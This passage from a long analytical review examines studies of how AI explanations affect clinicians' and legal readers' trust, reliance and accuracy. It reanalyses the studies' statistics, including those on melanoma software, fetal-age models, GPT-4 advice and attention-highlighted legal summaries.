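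| Confidence in own diagnosis | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the software when it was wrong | 63% | 67.9% |

The clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 66.2% when they worked alone, and it rose when they saw the software's diagnosis. Adding the software's reasons significantly raised their trust and confidence but not their accuracy, though the later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a small gain in accuracy. With the reasons, clinicians also agreed with wrong advice more often. This increase was not significant, but the plausible range runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 11, so the study can't rule out a substantial increase in overreliance.

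Chanda and colleagues report that trust rose by 17.52% and confidence by 12.25%, but both averages in the table rose by only about 3.5%, or a quarter of a point. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change on each image, which give more weight to rises than to falls. Suppose a clinician's trust goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another. Her average trust stays at 3, but the two changes, +100% and −50%, average to a rise of 25%. The small increase in trust is still statistically significant.

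The reasons also gave clinicians a cue for when to trust the software, because the labels showed when it had found no strong evidence for any characteristic. Yet average trust was almost the same when the software was certain (6.95) as when it was uncertain (6.96). If the uncertain predictions were less reliable, as the labels implied, clinicians should have trusted them less. Their confidence was only slightly higher for certain predictions (7.82) than for uncertain ones (7.69).

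Trust depended much more on whether the clinician agreed with the software. Across the two rounds, trust averaged 7.55 when they gave the same diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. Agreement is some evidence that the software is right, since two independent diagnoses are more likely to match on the correct answer than on the same mistake. But agreement doesn't help when both are wrong, which is when a clinician most needs a warning.

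Some of the rise in trust and confidence may also have come from familiarity with the images or the software. Everyone saw the reasons in the last round, when most of the clinicians were looking at the images for the third time, and no group saw the plain diagnosis twice for comparison.

### How five psychologists came to trust a model

Ratings show little about why trust develops. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists from the nine-person screening team of an online clinic in Denmark while they used a prototype. The model uses a patient's questionnaires to predict which treatment is suitable, with options for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and a specific phobia. For each treatment, a shape on the screen shows how likely it is to be suitable, and the shape's width shows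 how uncertain the prediction is. The answers and scores that count for and against the prediction appear below the shape.

Kelly and colleagues describe trust developing in four steps. The psychologists first saw a possible use for the tool, mainly to save time. They then worked out how it reached its predictions, considered the risks, and decided when they would rely on it. They would let the model send clear cases on to an interview, provided it also checked for suicide risk, but they wouldn't let it make a diagnosis. One objected to rejecting any patient automatically. The psychologists also wanted the model to read what patients had written in their own words, which the prototype couldn't do.

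The order of the steps may partly reflect the interview, which also moved from general attitudes to trying the tool and then to discussing trust. The conditions are more informative because they came from the psychologists' knowledge of where a mistake would do harm.

The explanations sometimes helped the psychologists catch mistakes. One fictional patient had low scores on all the questionnaires but had answered yes to a question about having a phobia. Several participants overlooked this answer until the tool pointed them to it. That is a good reason to value the tool, though one case is little evidence of how often it is right.

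Kelly and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model's reasoning matches one's own, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of its performance. Nobody had shown the psychologists any accuracy figures, so they had to rely almost entirely on intrinsic trust. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it", but then wondered whether psychologist and model might both be wrong. The doubt was reasonable because the model had learned from the treatments that the clinic's psychologists had chosen for past patients. Its agreement with a psychologist from the same clinic was therefore not independent evidence that either was right.

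### A trust score of 100%

*A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (Al-bakri, Wan Bejuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a "100% trust score" for a system that explains its diagnoses with SHAP, heat maps and text. Of the five doctors who took part, one expressed full trust and four expressed conditional trust, meaning that they understood the diagnosis but wanted further clarification.

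The trust score is the percentage of participants who trust the model. Al-bakri and colleagues counted conditional trust as trust, which gives 5/5, or 100%. Counting only full trust would have given 20%. On confidence in explainable AI, their table of individual doctors lists two as "Strongly Agree", two as "Agree" and one as "Neutral". Scored from 1 to 5, those answers average 4.2. The paper is inconsistent about the doctors' experience. In one place all five have more than ten years, in another all have six to ten, and in the table three have more than ten and two have six to ten.

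Al-bakri and colleagues call the survey a pilot and advise caution because of its size, but in their conclusion they treat the score as a sign of strong confidence in the model's decisions. A survey of 500 doctors would have the same problem, because the formula counts a doctor who wants more information before relying on a diagnosis the same as one who would rely on it now.

### Raising trust or calibrating it

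Many researchers argue that explanations should calibrate trust instead of raising it. Calibrated trust is high when the system is likely to be right and low when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases, and clinicians rate their trust at 6 whether it is right or wrong. One explanation raises trust to 7 in every case. Another raises it to 7 when the system is right and lowers it to 4 when it is wrong, for an average of 6.4. The first explanation raises average trust more, but only the second helps clinicians tell good advice from bad.

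*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that support this argument. Plausible but incorrect explanations could manipulate people's trust. People made better decisions about when to rely on a system when explanations showed where and why it might fail. Developers who aim only for higher trust have a reason to leave these weaknesses out of explanations.

Some authors doubt that trust requires explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus. One side doubts that anyone could trust their health to a decision whose origins are unknown. The other replies that clinicians need to know that a tool is accurate and reliable, not how it produced each result. Accuracy figures are more direct evidence than explanations of whether trust is warranted,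 and neither the Italian judges nor the Danish psychologists appear to have received any. But an odd explanation can sometimes alert a clinician to a problem with the result for an individual patient, which accuracy figures can't do.

The reply to the calibration argument is that experts won't use a system without some initial trust, and a system can't help anyone if it isn't used. In the acute-care survey reported in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, only 47% of clinicians agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights, while 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust. Chanda and colleagues similarly argue that greater trust in their software can lead more clinicians to adopt it.

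This is a good argument for giving experts a reason to try a system, but they can try it without relying on it. The HIV clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* wanted to use an AI tool alongside their own judgment at first and let it earn their trust gradually. This requires little trust at first and can produce evidence that justifies trust later, as long as clinicians find out when the tool was wrong. Dermatologists can find out from the laboratory result after a suspicious mole is removed. At the Danish clinic, an interview would reveal that the model had wrongly let a patient through, but the psychologists might never find out if it wrongly turned a patient away.

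## Diagnostic accuracy and reliance on right and wrong advice

A clinician's trust in a system affects patients only through the clinician's decisions. To test whether explanations improve those decisions, researchers need to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. Suppose radiologists diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 80% when they see an AI system's answer, and 81% when they also see its explanation. The answer added ten percentage points and the explanation added one. An experiment that compared only the unaided radiologists with those who saw both would show a gain of eleven points, but not how much of it came from the explanation.

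### What a count of positive studies can show

In Ud Din and colleagues' 51 medical imaging studies, explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments and improved decisions almost as often, in 23 of 34. Of the other 11 assessments of decisions, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found a decline.

The count does not measure how much decisions improve. A gain of half a point and a gain of ten points each count as one positive study, and a study with a single clinician counts as much as one with 118. Study size also affects which studies find an improvement, because a small study can easily miss a real improvement and a large study can detect an improvement too slight to matter.

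The review also accepted two baselines: clinicians who had the AI's answer without an explanation, and clinicians who had no AI. In one of its positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a heat map. The review lists this as a rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the AI's answer alone accounted for 5.2 of those 6 percentage points. The heat map added the other 0.8 points, which was not a statistically significant gain.

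Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, including the one with the neurosurgeons. In another of the eight, 45 physicians in a working emergency department saw predictions for real patients from an AI system with heat maps, and did not change their diagnoses. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), a third, describes a breast cancer experiment in which 28 clinicians received different amounts of explanation. More explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis, and according to the review, the most detailed explanations made diagnosis worse.

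### A small gain in melanoma diagnosis

The eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* isolated the effect of the explanation. Its 76 dermatologists first diagnosed 16 images, eight melanomas and eight moles, with only the software's answer to help them. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with both the answer and the reasons for it. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with the reasons, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

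Each of the 16 images is worth 6.25 points, so a rise of 2.8 points is a little under half an image per dermatologist. The rise is statistically significant, but the split between those who improved and those who got worse is weaker evidence. If the reasons made no difference, and each of the 54 dermatologists whose score changed was as likely to go up as down, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time. The reasons also did not necessarily harm the 20 whose scores fell, because anyone who judges the same 16 images twice, weeks apart, may well change their mind about one or two.

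The same group's earlier study of trust in melanoma software found a gain of only 0.9 points from adding reasons. The researchers suggest several causes for the difference. The newer software was more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to stop to rate their trust and confidence. The newer software also showed only its most confident reason, while the older version included weak ones, and the shorter explanation may have been more useful.

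The dermatologists may also have improved just by agreeing with the software more. In the cases analysed for eye movements, they agreed with it 85.5% of the time when they saw only its answer and 87.4% of the time when they saw its reasons. The software scored 86.5% on the test set that supplied the images, above the dermatologists' average. Agreeing with it more often would therefore tend to raise their scores, even if the reasons didn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

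### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

A small average gain can also come from large gains for some experts and losses for others. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart: unaided, then with a model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The model compares each image with prototypes from its training data, and the explanation showed the closest matches, with heat maps.

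The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations. The second fall was not significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates every time.

Six of the ten participants improved from the second stage to the third, by between 0.2 and 7.1 days, and four got worse, by between 0.4 and 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most had agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing the explanations and agreed with 98% afterwards. This participant said that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust and understanding. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and had stopped revealing its predictions. This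 participant's average error rose by 4.4 days.

Both reactions make sense. Some of the matches came from fetuses of quite different ages, and one participant complained that the boxes and heat maps were often unrelated to the test image. A clinician who sees an absurd explanation for a model's estimate has some grounds for ignoring the estimate. Here that was usually a mistake, because the estimates were good even when the explanations looked bad. One participant with perfect agreement in both stages didn't find the explanations useful and said that proof of the model's accuracy would be enough explanation.

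Nicolson and colleagues found that participants' age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations. Participants who afterwards rated the explanations as helpful tended to be those whose errors had fallen (a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). This result is tentative because the study had only ten participants, and a hospital couldn't use ratings given afterwards to decide in advance who should see explanations. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the fetus and compare the measurements with a growth chart, and aren't trained to judge gestational age by eye.

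### Appropriate reliance

The participant who stopped looking at the predictions risked missing right advice, while the one who accepted nearly all of them risked following wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. To measure it, researchers need to know what the expert would have answered without the advice, because an expert who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer independently.

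Suppose an expert and an AI system each diagnose 100 cases. Both are right in 55, only the AI is right in 25, only the expert is right in 15, and neither is right in 5. Alone, the expert scores 70% and the AI scores 80%. The expert then sees the AI's answers and switches to some of them. The expert makes 15 correct switches and 5 wrong ones when shown only the answers, and 20 correct and 9 wrong when also shown explanations.

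| Who was right at first | Cases | Expert right after seeing the answer | Expert right after seeing answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the expert | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 81 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, so a study that measured only accuracy would report a small benefit. But overreliance nearly doubles, from 5 wrong switches to 9. The explanation makes the expert more willing to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, and accuracy rises only because the AI is right more often than the expert when they disagree.

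The same calculation works for any expert and system:

accuracy = B + A × r + E × s

B is the share of cases that both the expert and the AI get right, A is the share that only the AI gets right, and E is the share that only the expert gets right. The rate r is how often the expert switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and s is how often the expert keeps their own answer when only the expert is right. With perfectly appropriate reliance, both rates would be 100% and accuracy in this example would be 95%. The explanation raised r from 60% to 80% but lowered s from 67% to 40%.

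Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the system. If the numbers were reversed, so that only the AI was right in 15 cases and only the expert in 25, the same change in the two rates would lower accuracy from about 81% to 77%. An explanation that helps in a hospital with a good model could therefore do harm in one with a poor model, even if clinicians react to it in the same way. The severity of the errors also matters. If the extra wrong switches are missed melanomas and the extra correct ones only spare patients a biopsy, patients may be worse off at 81% accuracy than at 80%.

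An estimate of fetal age is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues compared the model's error with the error of the participant's first estimate. If the true age is 210 days, a participant who first estimates 190 relies appropriately by moving towards a model estimate of 203, while one who first estimates 208 overrelies by moving towards a model estimate of 220. Participants relied appropriately on 65.8% of images when they saw only the model's estimates and 69.2% when they also saw explanations, but the difference was not significant. With explanations, underreliance (ignoring the model when it was closer) was more than twice as common as overreliance.

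### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

A good system makes few mistakes, so some researchers deliberately add wrong advice to studies that might otherwise contain hardly any because they use a small set of ordinary cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions with or without image-based explanations.

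The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard ones raised it. At these rates, a hospital that showed predictions without explanations would lose accuracy overall if more than about one in five predictions were biased. With explanations, the threshold would be about one in three.

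Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not let clinicians catch a model's errors, although regulators had hoped they would. Explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not significant, and the plausible range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore rules out that these explanations cancel the harm of a biased model, but they may still reduce that harm by a useful amount.

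Other researchers, also in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation. They had 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI tool that was right six times and wrong twice. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, while others saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, too close to distinguish with so few wrong cases.

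The physicians also accepted advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so they were probably unaware of the effect. Overall, diagnostic accuracy was about five points higher with boxes than with examples, but three quarters of the advice was right, and the difference would have been smaller if the tool had been wrong more often. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand to imitate a good system, and a real model's explanations might be less convincing.

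Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two that they increased the risk, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both successful designs were meant to counter overreliance. One deliberately added some friction to the clinician's use of the AI, and the other presented contrasting explanations, like the two sides in a court case. Explanations that only support the system's answer have been much less successful.

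### Explanations written by language models

A written argument could help physicians find errors more easily than a heat map does, because it contains claims they can check. It could also make the errors more persuasive.

In an experiment with 101 radiologists, Spitzer and colleagues compared three formats of GPT-4's advice with no advice. Radiologists who read a chain of thought scored highest, 12.2 points above the group without advice. The other two formats produced no significant gain.

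| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the result to radiologists judging advice better when they can follow the reasoning. The last column only partly supports this explanation. Radiologists rejected wrong advice far more often with a chain of thought than with a ranked list, but no more often than with a single diagnosis that had little or no explanation. These rates also rest on very few cases, since the chain of thought was wrong in only four of the 20, and the formats were not all wrong on the same cases.

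Radiologists were also slightly more likely to accept a correct diagnosis when the chain of thought behind it was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). If they had been checking the steps closely, the faulty reasoning should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. Perhaps the cases with faulty reasoning were easy enough that the radiologists already knew the answer.

The chain of thought helped partly because GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a single diagnosis. That one case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points by which the chain-of-thought group beat the single-diagnosis group. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain of thought still came out ahead. When they kept only the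 cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, its advantage was no longer significant. The chain-of-thought group scored 94.0%, the ranked-list group 95.8% and the single-diagnosis group 89.6%. They rightly object that this second analysis leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference, but in those cases the formats differed in the quality of their advice as well as in how they explained it. The experiment is good evidence for asking a model to reason step by step, but weaker evidence that reading the steps helps the radiologist.

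In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a program that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and gives a language model's answer with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with CORA's answer and citations. They also judged whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

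The researchers then calculated the two rates in the formula above, once for answers that the physician thought at least one citation supported and once for all other answers.

| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

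Physicians were much more willing to follow CORA's advice when a citation seemed to support it, whether the advice was right or wrong. This is the same pattern as in the worked example, but stronger. Chanda and colleagues emphasise that in 15 of 23 cases, a physician gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that seemed to have a source.

However, the physicians decided for themselves which citations were supportive, so the table can't show that citations caused the switches. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Everyone also saw the citations, so separating their effect from that of the answer would require a group that saw CORA's answers without sources.

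The table also shows that underreliance was a larger problem than overreliance. Physicians gave up 17 correct answers by following CORA when it was wrong, but left 61 mistakes uncorrected by not following it when it was right.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to see an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or text written by GPT-4V, a model that can read images. In a parallel experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether a spot was a melanoma or a mole.

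The public gained most from the written explanations, which raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the answer alone. Written explanations raised accuracy more than the answer alone when the AI was right (13.4 points compared with 8.6), but also lowered it more when the AI was wrong (21.1 points compared with 14.6). The average effect was positive because the AI was right about ten of the 12 images each person saw.

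The physicians, by contrast, did best with the prediction alone and gained least from the written explanations, Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT report on the published version. Wrong explanations did not mislead them. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

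That is plausible, but the physicians had few correct answers for wrong advice to overturn. They had to name the disease from a photograph, without options to choose from, and on their own their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. CORA's physicians were right about 71% of the time on their own, so they had far more correct answers to abandon, and some of them did abandon correct answers. Only about 38 physicians saw each type of explanation, so the ranking of the four types is also uncertain.

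In both groups, people who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis did worse when the AI was wrong than people who made their diagnosis first. A hospital could have clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, whatever kind of explanation it uses, though this would take clinicians time.

### When the system is more accurate than the expert

In several of these studies, the system alone did better than the experts who used it. The fetal-age model's error was 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 days for clinicians who saw its explanations. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 outperformed every group of radiologists. The counts published for CORA imply that its answers were right in 87.5% of the physicians' decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians achieved with its help.

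If a system is more accurate than the physician, the simplest way to raise accuracy is for the physician to accept all of its advice. An explanation can then do harm by giving the physician a reason to reject that advice. On this view, the sonographer who lost interest in the model would have been better off without the heat maps. Explanations would still have uses, such as letting a patient contest a decision, but they would not improve the diagnosis.

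Even the more accurate party is sometimes wrong. In the CORA experiment, at least one of the two, physician or CORA, was right in 94% of decisions. A physician who always knew which of them to believe would have beaten CORA alone by more than six percentage points. An explanation that helped with that choice would be valuable even to someone much less accurate than the system.

CORA's citations carried some information of this kind. When the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, it was the physician in 16% of the cases with a citation that seemed supportive and in 33% of the cases without one. The lack of such a citation was therefore a warning sign, but even then CORA was right twice as often as the physician, so a physician who wanted only to maximise accuracy should have deferred to it in both situations. An explanation can improve on deferring every time only if it identifies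 some cases in which the expert is more likely to be right than the system. None of the explanations in these experiments has clearly done so.

This becomes harder as systems improve. If a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the expert could correct two of its five errors, an expert who overrules it in ten cases will do more harm than good, even if the ten include both correctable errors. To be useful, an explanation would have to flag very few cases and usually be right about them. It would help if the expert could check the explanation without solving the whole case again, for example by confirming that a laboratory value the system relied on belongs to the right patient.

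A system's advantage over doctors can also disappear at a new hospital. The melanoma software in the eye-tracking study scored 86.5% on images like those it had trained on, but 76.9% on images from a clinic that had supplied none of its training data. Dermatologists using the software scored 82.7%, between those two scores, but they didn't diagnose the second set of images and might have found those harder too. Even so, a clinic that told its staff to defer to the software because of the first score would be relying on an advantage it had not tested on its own patients.

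## Speed, accuracy and reading in legal work

Legal conclusions can rarely be checked against anything as definite as the laboratory result researchers can use to check a melanoma diagnosis. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a ten-year delay breached a client's right to a fair trial. A court may side with one, but a higher court can reverse its judgment, and the lawyer who turns out to be wrong may still have given sound advice.

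Branting (2020) points out in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* that adjudicators must justify every decision, whether or not a tool helped them reach it. An explanation that drew a judge's attention to a neglected fact could therefore improve the reasons for a judgment without changing who wins. Counting correct outcomes would not measure that improvement.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) knew of no established measures of the quality of legal work, so in *Building a Better Lawyer* they assembled their own for reading a complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit. They timed the readers and counted correct answers to factual questions about the text. They also asked whether the plaintiff should win, since an AI reading aid should not change a reader's view of the merits. For the readers' written reasons, they measured length, reading level and how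 much wording was copied from the complaint. None of these measures shows whether the reasons are legally sound, so a long answer in the reader's own words would score well even if it misstated the statute.

### Two editors checking machine summaries

In *Towards Explainable AI*, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) tested highlighted text as an explanation with editors at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, where the researchers also worked. The editors are trained lawyers who produce summaries of the allegations in new court cases. A neural network now drafts the summaries, and the editors check each draft against a document of 10 to 100 pages. In a blind test, editors judged about 75% of the network's drafts publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by other editors.

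The researchers tried two kinds of highlighting. As the network writes each word of a summary, it gives every word of the source a weight, called an attention score. For attention highlights, the researchers averaged these scores and shaded the document in blue, darker for higher scores. For source highlights, they used a separate formula to mark the sentences in the document worded most like the finished summary.

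Two editors took part, each with more than ten years' experience. In the first round, both checked summaries of the same 22 cases. One editor saw attention highlights on 11 of them, and the other saw highlights on the remaining 11. Three weeks later, they did the same with source highlights and new cases. The table gives the median time per case in seconds.

| | Editor 1 | Editor 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
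| Round 1, attention highlights | 73.3 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| Round 1, no highlights | 131.7 | 170.7 | 148.0 |
| Round 2, source highlights | 117.0 | 129.5 | 117.9 |
| Round 2, no highlights | 72.2 | 128.0 | 119.5 |

Attention highlights saved a median of 37% of the time per case, and source highlights saved almost nothing. But Editor 1's time without highlights fell by nearly a minute in the second round, to about the same as the first-round time with them. Practice or easier cases may have caused that drop, which is as large as the apparent saving from attention highlights. The first round is still some evidence that highlights save time, because they went with faster work for both editors and on both sets of cases, but it covers only two people.

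Both editors said they trusted the summaries with attention highlights and were neutral about those with source highlights. The attention shading gave them the impression that the network had processed the whole case. One editor felt confident that a case involved no injuries, reasoning that the light blue shading would have marked any. That inference is risky because the network had no attention scores for anything after the first 4,800 words, and a long complaint has many more.

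The editors may also have worked faster because they trusted the attention highlights more. They double-checked the source highlights because they doubted them, and checked the attention highlights less. If they checked too little, some errors may have reached publication faster. Norkute and colleagues did not measure the quality of the edited summaries, and suggest that independent reviewers do so in a larger study. In at least one case, the attention highlights helped an editor catch an error. The summary described a car accident, but the dispute was about insurance.

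### Highlights for predicting a decision

Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, used attention scores for a different purpose, to choose which words to highlight in a case. The cases were disputes over internet domain names at the World Intellectual Property Organization. To win, a trademark owner must show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the other side has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the other side registered and used it in bad faith. The attention scores came from a network that predicted the outcome from the text of the case.

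In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of decisions, though a study of this size could miss a modest effect. Branting nevertheless regarded the attempt as ineffective and proposed a different approach. He argues that an explanation is useful to a litigant or adjudicator only if its concepts have a legal meaning or refer to the facts of the case. A network's attention scores are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

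His alternative predicts in two stages. Separate models first check for 46 factual features, such as whether the domain name contains the whole trademark, and another model then predicts the decision from those features. A litigant could learn that the claim looks weak because nothing in it suggests confusing similarity, and could see which facts would supply the missing support. Branting bases this proposal on an analysis of what litigants and adjudicators have to do, and says research on what litigants need is badly lacking.

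### The reading habits of law students

In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (2023), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues examined whether highlights change how people read. They had 206 students from nine American law schools read three complaints and answer questions about them. The complaints concerned race discrimination at work, fraud in a property company and a debt collector's false claims. The summaries and attention highlights came from the same network that Norkute and colleagues had tested.

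The 2023 paper compares the reading habits of students who had only the summary with those of students who also had highlights. According to the 2024 paper, the same 206 students were in four groups, including one with no AI and one with highlights but no summary. The comparison therefore seems to cover only about half of the students.

Every second, the software recorded which lines were on the student's screen. The researchers used this to calculate each part of the document's share of the reading time. The shares hardly differed between the two groups in any of the three complaints, and they did not closely follow the highlights. Nielsen and colleagues find this reassuring, because a lawyer who read only the highlighted parts would hand over some professional judgment to the software.

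However, the measure is coarse. A screen shows many lines at once, so a student's eyes could jump from one highlight to the next without changing the recorded position.

In the property fraud complaint, the students with highlights moved more steadily through the text from beginning to end. The difference was highly significant (p < 0.0001), but the test statistic is so large that the researchers must have counted thousands of moments of scrolling as separate observations. Moments from the same student are not independent, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers checked that no single student had produced the result, and they describe it only as a possible effect.

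In the 2024 paper, students with highlights alone took 941 seconds on average, about 30% less than the 1,338 seconds of those with no AI. Students with only the summary were no faster than those with no AI. Every group answered between 85.4% and 87.7% of the factual questions correctly, and neither views on the merits nor the measures of effort changed detectably. The test for equal accuracy could rule out only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is nearly seven percentage points, so a small loss of accuracy remains possible. The researchers also chose the time comparisons after seeing the data.

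Nielsen and colleagues chose only from complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready for publication, 58 of the 100 available. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when the network gets a case wrong. In the medical experiments, explanations most often failed to help when the AI was wrong.

### Why the highlighting studies disagree

The unchanged reading shares are consistent with the faster work that Norkute and colleagues found, because a student who reads every section 30% faster still spends the same share of the total time on each. The studies do conflict on time savings, which two of them found and the one by Branting and colleagues did not.

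The results may have differed because the networks were trained for different tasks. The summarising network was trained on 800,000 court cases with summaries by editors, so its attention scores tended to be highest for the allegations, which a reader has to find anyway. A network that predicts outcomes may give weight to any wording that tends to accompany a win, whether or not it bears on the merits. Expertise is an unlikely cause of the difference, because both veteran editors and law students worked faster with highlights. The technique alone can't explain it either, since all three studies used attention scores.

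The readers' tasks differed too. The editors and students were looking for statements in a document and could tell when they had found them. Someone deciding a domain-name dispute has to find the facts and then weigh them, and highlights help only with finding them.

This seems to me the wrong place for certainty, but the difference in tasks fits all the results best.

Students with highlights did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted, which counts against this idea. But they had no time limit and mostly found the answers anyway, so the highlights could have helped them find the answers sooner without changing their scores. The software recorded when students answered each question, so comparing times for highlighted and unhighlighted answers would be a more direct test.

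The time savings are also weak evidence that explanations help. The fastest students never saw the summary, so the highlights could not explain it and served only to mark up the text. Students who had both the summary and the highlights saved less time, although the difference was not significant by the usual standard. The editors, too, used the lighter highlights partly to find details to add to the summary. These studies mostly support highlighting as a reading aid rather than as an explanation of a summary.

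### Predicting verdicts with an expert-built model

In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) gave people an account of the law instead of highlights. At the University of Liverpool, 41 final-year students predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair trial. Eleven studied computer science, 20 studied law but had not taken a human rights course, and ten were law students with specific knowledge of the European Convention on Human Rights or Article 6.

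Nineteen of the students also learned an expert-built model of Article 6, a hierarchy like the one Steging and colleagues used to generate their fair-trial cases. All the students trained for two hours and worked for eight. For each case, they made one prediction after reading the circumstances and another after reading the relevant law. Halfway through, they received eight practice cases with the real verdicts.

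The table combines these results with the agreement figures from *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon). The kappa is a version for more than two raters.

| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.102 | 0.074 |
| Agreement between students | 70.9% | 68.6% |
| Kappa | 0.258 | 0.236 |
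| Predictions per student | 99.0 | 76.5 |

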